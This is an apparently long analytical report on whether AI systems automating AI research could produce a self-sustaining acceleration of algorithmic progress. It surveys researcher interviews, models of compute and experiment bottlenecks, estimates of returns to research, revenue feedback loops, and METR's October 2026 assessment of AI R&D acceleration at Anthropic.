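In March 2024, Forethought asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies about most of these possibilities. The interviewer asked them to imagine each of their colleagues replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but 30 times the speed. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would get extra compute to run the copies.

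Each researcher first estimated how long a past project of at least a month would take with this help. They then estimated how long several years of ordinary AI progress would take, and how much particular savings would speed up their experiments. The table shows their answers as multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller runs | Better allocation of staff and chips | Overall AI progress |
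|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | About the same as removing bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | Very large | Little | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 | 3, rising to 5–10 |

Forethought summarises the speed-ups in the last column as 2 to 20 times, although the first researcher thought that three years of progress would still take two years. A change in the last column means that the researcher gave different answers for short and long periods. The fourth expected the speed-up to shrink over ten years, while the first and fifth expected it to grow.

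The separate savings don't match the overall guesses. The third researcher's savings multiply to at least 400, but that researcher expected AI progress to be only 20 times as fast, so some savings must overlap or something else must limit progress. The fifth researcher's savings multiply to about 1.5 at most, so most of the speed-up that researcher expected must come from elsewhere, such as better ideas. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Forethought found the five through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

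The interviews held researchers' skill constant, while Lifland and Kokotajlo's survey of eight researchers, which Forethought cites, varied it. The median guess in the survey was that research would go six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The interviewees' guesses for the speed-up from 900 times more thinking range from below sixfold to above it, so raising everyone to the level of the best may help about as much as 900 times more thinking at existing skill levels. The samples are tiny and the two groups answered different questions, but the comparison suggests that a good researcher gets much more out of each experiment.

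### Choosing, designing and stopping experiments

One interviewee thought that a few experiments account for most of the value of research. If so, a company that chose better experiments could learn far more from the same chips. AI systems doing research could read the whole literature, which no person can do, and share each result with all their colleagues at once. But another interviewee thought that good researchers already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments about what to try next.

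Researchers also waste compute when they can't tell whether a change has improved a model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as one of the worst bottlenecks at AI companies, because models soon become too capable for the existing tests. AI could build many of the new tests, but running an agent through long tasks takes a lot of compute.

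Stopping failed experiments early saves compute. Suppose nine out of ten experiments fail, and an AI monitor can detect each failure a quarter of the way through. The average experiment then uses about a third of its planned compute, so the same chips can run three times as many. Even detecting every failure immediately would allow only ten times as many. Stopping early also risks discarding methods that do poorly at first but would have done well later, much as researchers with little compute may discard methods that work only at scale.

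### Smaller runs

A small experiment can replace a large one if its result extrapolates to the larger scale. As evidence that this can work, Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Three test runs, using a thousandth, a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of a full run's compute, would together use about 0.11 per cent of that compute, so a company could run about 900 such series with the compute needed for one full-scale test.

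Predicting how a known method scales is easier than finding out whether a new one works. According to the interviewees, generative adversarial networks (an older way of generating images) worked only at larger scales. Training on human ratings of model answers helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Small measurement errors grow when extrapolated. If a model's loss falls in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is compute, an error of 0.002 in the exponent becomes an error of 1.4 per cent in the predicted loss at a thousand times the compute. Reducing the loss by 1.4 per cent takes about 1.3 times as much compute, so small runs can identify a method that cuts compute 20-fold but may not show whether another cuts it by 20 per cent. Most of the modern Transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than half, so this uncertainty affects a good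 part of ordinary research.

Companies already run small experiments before large ones, so AI would extend an existing practice. AI coding reduces the time needed to program experiments, which is often the main bottleneck for small ones. It does little to reduce the need for compute, the main bottleneck for large ones.

### Bugs and faster code

Programming errors waste little compute in large runs because researchers remove most of them at small scale. The interviewees expected that avoiding a wider range of mistakes would save more compute. One such mistake is running an experiment that has no programming errors but addresses the wrong question. Reinforcement learning would benefit most because it is especially prone to errors.

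Today's systems are still far from the flawless work the interviewer asked about. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's best model scored 68 per cent on a test of debugging research systems, up from 50 per cent for its predecessor.

AI can also rewrite the code that runs on the chips. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had gotten more output from the same hardware through caching and better kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. It credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with making several of these improvements on its own. AI is well suited to this work because the gains are easy to verify, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of them have low limits. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement to it can do more than double its speed.

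Fixing bugs and filling idle chips help only until the waste is gone. If half of a company's experiments are worthless, avoiding them can double its useful research only once. Running smaller experiments and choosing them better have no such obvious limit, but they depend on how accurately researchers can predict results.

### Research that needs few large runs

Scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) need much less compute than training a new model. One interviewee thought that a lack of skilled people limits fine-tuning more than a lack of compute does, so abundant AI labour could produce many more specialised models. However, it isn't clear how much these methods can achieve without a better underlying model.

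AI labour could also produce training data. Another interviewee suggested organising many AI systems into a bureaucracy that does better work than any single one, then training the next model to imitate its results. The next generation would start from a higher level and could repeat the process. But producing the data takes inference compute, and the company needs some way to recognise good work.

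Robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors need data that can come only from the physical world, and it arrives slowly compared with AI thought. Collecting millions of examples of every kind of job might also take years or decades. Forethought investigated this objection and concluded that data shortages were unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. Research on AI itself depends less on such data, since much of it happens on computers.

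Eth and Davidson even consider moving from machine learning to systems that AI researchers design explicitly, with little or no training. This would eliminate the need for large experiments, but nobody has shown that it can work. They caution that such workarounds may be slower than the experiments they replace.

### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

When training a model of a given quality takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments that train such a model. Davidson considers this a serious flaw in the bottleneck argument, because researchers can run more experiments even when they have no more chips.

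If the same improvements also halve the compute needed to run each AI researcher, both inputs to research double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ.

Experiments and AI labour may not become cheaper at the same rate, since most experiments involve training and AI labour runs on inference. A version of the model that emerged from an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work gives each its own efficiency, *A_E* for experiments and *A_L* for labour:

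dA_E/dt ∝ A_E^(1−β_E) × R^λ

dA_L/dt ∝ A_L^(1−β_L) × R^λ

Here *R* combines *A_E* × *E*, the effective supply of experiments, with *A_L* × *K*, the effective supply of AI labour. The two β values describe how quickly each kind of improvement gets harder to find.

With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, making both labour and experiments ten times as efficient multiplies research effort by 10. If labour becomes ten times as efficient but experiments become twice as efficient, research effort is multiplied by 3.9. If labour improves tenfold and experiments don't improve at all, it is multiplied by 2.4.

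Whitfill concluded that when σ is below 1, the slower-growing efficiency determines the long-run outcome. Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips then requires λ to exceed β for both experiments and labour, unless β_L is negative, which means that every advance in AI labour makes the next one easier. When σ is above 1, the faster-growing efficiency determines the outcome, and λ needs to exceed β in only one of the two equations.

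This changes what Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of σ imply. If the compute needed per experiment never fell, a σ below 1 would rule out acceleration on fixed chips in all but the exceptional case. If it does fall, acceleration depends mainly on whether the number of experiments those chips can run grows as fast as AI labour.

There is reason to expect research experiments to gain efficiency more slowly than frontier training. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms have improved more slowly for small models than at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the rates as about 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year. If a company relies on small experiments, the compute they require would fall at the slower rate. But experiments that generate data or test agents consist largely of inference, and if they make up a growing share of research, the gap should narrow.

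### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if researchers learn mainly from runs close in size to the largest ones. When algorithms improve, a company usually trains a more capable model with the same compute, and a realistic test of that model takes as much compute as before. The company can run more experiments at the old level of capability, but experiments at the new level are as limited as before. It could stop training more capable models for a while and study models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, but the results might not apply to better models.

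Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell for ten years without algorithmic progress slowing. Recent growth rates allow a rough test. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and the largest runs 4.5-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments falls by 27 per cent a year, or about 22-fold in a decade. Suppose research staff grow 2.5-fold a year, ρ is −0.4, and staff and experiments have equal weight at the start. Research effort then rises by 37 per cent in two years, falls back to roughly its starting level after five, and drops to a quarter of it after ten. On these assumptions, extra staff make up for the shortage of experiments for only a few years, so steady progress over a decade would be hard to explain, which supports Davidson's reply.

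However, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If near-frontier experiments were a hundred times more plentiful relative to staff when the decade began, research effort peaks in the sixth year and is still almost six times its starting level after ten years. In that case, a shortage could have begun only recently.

The number of near-frontier experiments probably did not fall within the leading companies either, since they have taken a growing share of the world's chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold per year after ChatGPT's release. If compute also became a third cheaper each year, the amount OpenAI bought grew about 5.5-fold per year, faster than the compute used in training runs. OpenAI could then have run more near-frontier experiments every year.

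The record also doesn't rule out a slowdown. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues ranges from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold progress a year, so a considerable change could go undetected. Some of the measured progress also came from older methods that save more compute as training runs grow. New discoveries could therefore have slowed while measured efficiency kept rising.

Davidson's reply makes it unlikely that progress has depended on a constant supply of near-frontier experiments throughout the decade. But researchers may still need some large runs to confirm work they do mostly at small scale. In that case, AI labour would help by selecting only the most promising methods for the large runs.

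### The chips that AI researchers use

A real company would have to find chips to run its AI researchers, which Forethought's interviewees didn't have to do for their AI colleagues. Inference Magazine argues that intelligence-explosion scenarios ignore this problem. If millions of AI researchers occupy the cluster that trained them, the company has nowhere to train their successor. The magazine guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 10 per cent for experiments.

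It also quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who guessed that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7, close to the α of two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill's guesses about spending imply. If σ is 1 and labour has the remaining weight of 0.3, the interviewees' 900-fold increase in labour would make research about eight times as fast.

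Inference Magazine concludes that a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. This overlooks the value of competent work on code and analysis that takes little compute. The table shows how a company should divide a fixed amount of research compute between AI researchers and experiments if ρ is −0.4 and α is 0.5. The first column gives the amount of work AI researchers could do with all of that compute, as a multiple of the human staff's work. The human staff keep working in every case.

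| Work AI could do with all research compute | Best share of compute for AI researchers | Research effort (today = 1) | Research effort if AI researchers had their own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 28% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The first row is consistent with Inference Magazine's view, since AI labour that needs this much compute isn't worth taking chips from experiments. As AI researchers come to need less compute, a company should use them, but the best share of chips to give them soon starts to fall because a few chips provide all the labour that the experiments can absorb. AI researchers and experiments therefore compete most for chips early on. A company could ease this competition by taking chips from customers. If the magazine's guess is right, moving a sixth of the chips that serve customers would double the compute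 for experiments, but the company would lose revenue.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which suggests that AI labour has begun to compete with experiments for that compute. If the share began at 0.1 per cent, it reached 10 per cent, near the bottom of the range in the table. If it began at 0.01 per cent, it reached only 1 per cent, and experiments have hardly lost anything yet. Either way, such growth can't continue for long, since a tenfold rise from 10 per cent would leave no compute for experiments.

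AI agents' use of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) inside OpenAI rose only about 22-fold over the same period. Each token may now take more compute, though the two figures may cover different kinds of work. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

### Training time

Even with enough chips, a company has to wait for training runs to finish. Pretraining a leading model can take several months, and if each generation of AI can design only a moderately better successor, these waits could limit how fast AI improves. Experiments also take time, and some can't start until another finishes. If one month-long experiment depends on the result of another, the two take two months, however fast the researchers think, unless the company runs fewer experiments at once and gives each one more chips.

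Faster algorithmic progress makes long training runs less attractive. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 35 per cent during a 100-day run. If progress is ten times faster (*m* = 10), it rises about 20-fold, so a model is badly out of date by the time its training ends.

The best response is to train for less time. If a company fixes its methods at the start of a run and uses the same chips throughout, the best length is the time in which algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. That is about 11 months when efficiency triples yearly, and 33 days with *m* = 10. The shorter run uses a tenth of the compute, but at the faster pace better algorithms make up for this in about 11 weeks. If research keeps accelerating, the best length keeps shrinking, and each time it halves, so does the training compute.

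Eth and Davidson expect companies to adapt by using part of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In their example, a 30-fold efficiency gain cuts each run to a third of its length and leaves a tenfold gain for a better model. Companies could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple simulation to estimate how much retraining would delay such an explosion. If training runs initially last 100 days, the simulated explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but extreme cases. If they initially last 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. A theoretical analysis in the same note gives shorter delays because it assumes that companies will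 already have cut their training times before the explosion begins.

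## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself without faster compute growth

The loop in which AI improves AI keeps speeding up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of further progress.

### Three outcomes of the research equation

The research equation from Jones's model of innovation is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, R^λ / A^β, which rises with research effort and falls as improvements get harder to find. λ is below 1 when people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The return to research is r = λ/β.

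If research effort stops growing, *A* keeps rising, but its growth rate keeps falling. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and both λ and β are 1. With *R* fixed, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.3 in the third.

Research effort might instead jump once by a factor *M*, because AI takes over part of the work, and then grow at its old rate as compute keeps its usual growth. Progress surges at first, but this makes further improvements harder to find, so the growth rate of *A* falls back to its old value once R^λ / A^β has returned to its old level. Since *R* is then *M* times higher than it would have been without the jump, *A* must be M^r times higher than it would have been.

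If r = 1 and efficiency triples yearly, a 32-fold jump in research effort (the ceiling at ρ = −0.2) eventually puts algorithms 3.2 years ahead of schedule. A 5.7-fold jump (the ceiling at ρ = −0.4) eventually puts them 1.6 years ahead. The years gained are calculated from the equation, not taken from published forecasts.

In the third case, research effort depends on *A* itself. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by φ per cent, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λφ − β). This growth rate rises with *A* when r × φ is above 1. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, φ is 1 and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

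The table shows how much efficiency rises each year. λ is 1 throughout, and *r* is 1 except in the last row, where it is 1.5.

| Research effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual growth | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Fixed | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| One 5.7-fold jump, then usual growth | 12× | 3.8× | 3.2× |
| One 32-fold jump, then usual growth | 65× | 4.0× | 3.2× |
| Grows in proportion to *A* | 3.9× | 13× | infinite before the year ends |

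A lower λ would spread the surge over more years, but algorithms would end up equally far ahead if *r* stayed the same. Progress in the last row starts more slowly than in the rows with jumps and overtakes them only later, so an early surge is weak evidence of whether the loop can sustain itself.

### A condition with three factors

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback from algorithms to research into two steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

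r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Here ε_CA is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and ε_RC is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. The product of the three factors is the percentage improvement that results when a 1 per cent improvement passes once through the loop. If the result is more than 1 per cent, the next round is bigger.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points, and they set *r* at 1. The loop then sustains itself if those 6.5 points raise research effort 2.7-fold, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent (1/6.5 is 0.154). Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

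They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, which is a fourfold gain spread over 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. With a gain of 9 per cent a point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, so each round of improvement is little more than half the size of the last.

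Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes only engineers' work, which is one part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Over the same 16 points, those gains would amount to only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The value of *r* is just as uncertain. When algorithmic efficiency grows steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year. They base the efficiency rate on the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and the research effort rate on growth in staff and chips. They leave out the compute used to run AI systems as researchers, because its share of research spending isn't public. If that compute has added much to the growth of research effort, *r* is lower than their assumptions imply.

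But if efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in 2026, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent a point. The estimated 9 per cent would then be enough, so the finding that the loop is too weak depends on the older, narrower estimate of algorithmic progress.

The 6.5 points come from a regression of the index on the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the best-measured factor, although it could be lower than 6.5 when compute is fixed if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

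The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If engineers had gained nothing from the first seven points and fourfold from the last nine, the recent gain would be 15 per cent a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

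ε_RC can also be estimated without surveys. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one more ECI point has the same effect as 15 to 30 per cent more compute for running AI researchers. If companies spend their research money efficiently, the effect of that point on research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, half of all research spending would have to go to AI researchers for the loop to reach the threshold. At 15 per cent, the whole budget would not quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the trade-off figures are out of date and combine two studies with different tasks and models.

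### What a weak loop can do

A loop that cannot sustain itself still amplifies progress from outside the loop. With a strength of 0.56, a 1 per cent improvement by human researchers leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If staff and experimental compute kept tripling each year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually rise about 12-fold a year instead of threefold. That corresponds to an *m* of 2.3, which would almost make up for a freeze in the size of training runs. With the smaller gains from METR's survey, *m* would be only 1.2 to 1.4.

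The boost is larger if training compute also keeps growing, because bigger training runs make the AI researchers more capable. A company's pace of progress can therefore rise and stay higher without a self-sustaining loop, as long as the company keeps adding people and chips at the usual rate.

### Growth spurts

The three elasticities can change, so a loop that is above the threshold today may fall below it later. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI is better at improving some parts of model training than others.

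Suppose training has two necessary parts that now use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises the overall gain to 1.98 times, and no improvement in that part can raise it past 2. Even if research on the first part keeps accelerating, progress in training stalls because the second part uses nearly all the compute.

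AI will probably first improve the parts of AI research where it can easily check the result, such as the speed of a program. A new network design is much harder to judge. If slow improvement in such areas stalls overall progress, the stall will end once AI learns to improve them too, so progress could come in spurts.

AI may become very good at optimising algorithms while its other abilities, which may need data from outside the company, improve slowly. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, though a better optimiser might also find methods that make AI more capable in general.

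### How large the return to research has been

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from the past by asking how many times software doubled when cumulative research doubled. They usually measure research by the number of researchers. The table shows their central figures, most of them from Epoch AI's studies. Tadepalli lists Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models and the range for chess.

| Field | *r* | Range |
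|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Solving systems of logical conditions | 3.5 | not given |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | not given |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given |

The last figure is the roughest. The median class of algorithms has improved 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

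Most of these studies measure only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think better scaffolding and fine-tuning could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities perhaps by another factor of two. They estimate an overall range of about 1 to 4. Computer hardware has had a higher *r*, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, although Eth and Davidson suspect both figures are somewhat too high.

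All the software figures come from periods when compute also grew, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and they wouldn't have that opportunity if the hardware stayed the same. For these reasons Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 when compute is fixed. The range is centered on 1 in proportional terms, so the question is open on this evidence.

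Small differences in *r* have large effects. In Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling of software takes 35 per cent longer than the last. With *r* at 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time, so if the first takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. The acceleration can't continue forever, because *r* must fall to zero as software approaches the best that any program could do on the same chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this limit lies just above the abilities of human researchers.

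### Simulations with fixed compute

Forethought ran a simulation in which better software feeds back into research while compute stays fixed, starting from its estimate of a 2 to 32 times initial speed-up from full automation. At least three years of ordinary AI progress fit into one year in 57 per cent of the runs, and at least ten years did in 18 per cent.

The return to research in these simulations has a median of 1.2 and ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought starts from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Post-training raises it to about 4. The lack of new compute for experiments lowers it to 3, and the loss of easy discoveries at new scales lowers it to 1.7. Forethought also assumes that software will be closer to its limit by 2030, which gives 1.2. Each adjustment involves a good deal of judgement.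 Without the doubling, the median would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start.

This *r* includes only the return to thinking, unlike the *r* in the research equation, because compute for experiments doesn't grow in the simulation. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, it is half the return to research effort as a whole, so a median of 1.2 implies that λ/β is 2.4. That is much more optimistic than the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

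At Forethought's median values, the acceleration is slight. Each doubling of software at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and progress begins to slow once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. Most of the speed comes from the initial speed-up. Since Forethought credits software with half of past AI progress, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, it would be enough for three years of progress in 60 per cent of Forethought's range and for ten years in 17 per cent, almost the same shares as in the simulations.

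The results are therefore better evidence about a large one-off jump than about self-sustaining acceleration. Much of the forecast can hold even if *r* is below 1, but most of it depends on the initial jump. The simulation also sets σ at 1, which means that more research effort can raise the pace of progress without limit. If the ceiling were 5.7 times the present pace, the initial jump could not reach the required six times, although experiments that need less compute could later raise the ceiling.

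Forethought assumes that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limit. It supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore reduce the calculations needed by about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

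The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from ways software might learn more efficiently than people. The brain has very many connections relative to the amount it experiences, and experts spend only a fraction of their lives studying their subject. AI systems could also learn from better material and share what they know directly. Forethought admits that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. The total is far beyond any gain on record, since the largest that Forethought cites from Epoch AI is two orders of magnitude in three years. Still, the limit matters less for whether AI could make three years of progress in one year than for whether it could make ten.

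In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The share of runs with at least three years of progress in a single year stays about the same, at 59 per cent, but the share with at least ten years of progress rises to 32 per cent. Forethought attributes the difference to the higher *r* and more distant limit it assumed in this version.

### When some research still needs people

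Full automation may be a long way off. In Tadepalli's model of research divided between AI and people, both the human staff and the compute that runs AI researchers stay fixed. AI can improve either by learning to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work with the same compute on tasks it can already do (efficiency).

Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 both for making AI more efficient and for teaching it new tasks, and the lower of the two returns determines the pace. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the company can do plenty of automated work but has to wait for its people to finish the rest. The total amount of AI labour doesn't grow if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, because the same chips have to cover more kinds of work.

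Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return on research at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace.

The return for capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's task horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better algorithms. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, measured in hours. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

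That 60 per cent is based on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. If Tadepalli had included all tasks longer than one hour, the return would have dropped to about 1.4, still above the threshold. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

Both returns are above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Only the efficiency return falls short in 37 per cent, only the capability return in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since it only reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

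The efficiency estimate combines very different measurements. Half of the weight is on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions with open models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, this fall implies a 3.2-fold efficiency gain each year, which on its own would give a return of 1.4. Another sixth of the weight is on the part of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on scale, which has grown only about 9 per cent a year and on its own would give a return of 0.1.

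Tadepalli notes that counting experimental compute, which the model leaves out, would raise research growth from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. The return for efficiency would then be 0.8, so progress would slow. On the other hand, a real company would probably keep hiring, and the model gives little weight to AI having better research judgement than any person, since it counts this only as an efficiency gain on tasks that AI can already do.

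### The loop through revenue

Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop through revenue and chip purchases adds to the feedback loop through research, so the two together can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when each is too weak to do so alone.

When spending on compute rises in step with revenue, the loop from revenue to larger training runs could sustain itself if each ECI point added about 15 per cent to revenue. Revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, while models have gained about 17 points a year. Even if better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point added only about 6.5 per cent, which gives the revenue loop a strength of 0.42. Adding the research loop's 0.56 brings the total to just below 1, and also buying more chips for research would raise it above 1.

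This total is too high if customers are spending more partly because they have learned to use existing models better, or if engineers overestimate their gains. Investors pay for much of the companies' spending, so compute can grow faster than revenue for a time and then fall short when that funding stops. The revenue loop works only by making compute grow faster. If shortages of power, chip factories or capital prevent that, the research loop has to cross the threshold on its own.

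### How much stronger the loop would have to be

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply that it would have to become less than twice as strong, rising from 9 to 15 per cent a point. But if AI has made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

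The gap also depends on *r*. If algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, the loop needs to be only 1.7 to 3.5 times stronger, even with the gains from METR's survey. Even a large gap could close quickly, since the loop's strength was close to zero a few years ago, when AI hardly helped with research. But the gap may not close if AI automates the easiest parts of research first and then adds less with each new model.

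The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction would keep self-improvement from running away. Friction matters a great deal in a loop because losses multiply. If each of the three factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is 20 per cent weaker than expected, the loop has about half its expected strength, while a 25 per cent gain in each factor nearly doubles it.

METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed, a rough figure based on interviews. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that spending more on AI researchers soon stops helping. However, the agents' result comes from a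 single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that this one missed.

Data could also slow progress. Companies may benefit only once from filtering pretraining text. Post-training data is easier to expand, and AI could help design the tasks used to train new models. Political resistance is harder to overcome with automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of $85 billion in American data centre projects cancelled over three years. Such cancellations mostly affect the supply of compute, but governments could also restrict the use of AI in research.

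In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts gave it a median chance of 20 per cent and the forecasters 8 per cent. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency previously tripled each year, tripling the growth rate of effective compute would require an *m* of about 5.7. A large enough one-off jump in research effort could raise *m* to that level for a year or so, but only a much stronger loop, or repeated jumps, could keep it there.

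## What developers' records show so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how fast a leading developer is progressing. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it.

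### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, its training compute, its headcount and its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also had the right to redact METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

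The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project think that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The statistical interval is narrower than that range, but Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that changing the method of analysis shifts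 METR's estimate by more than the interval.

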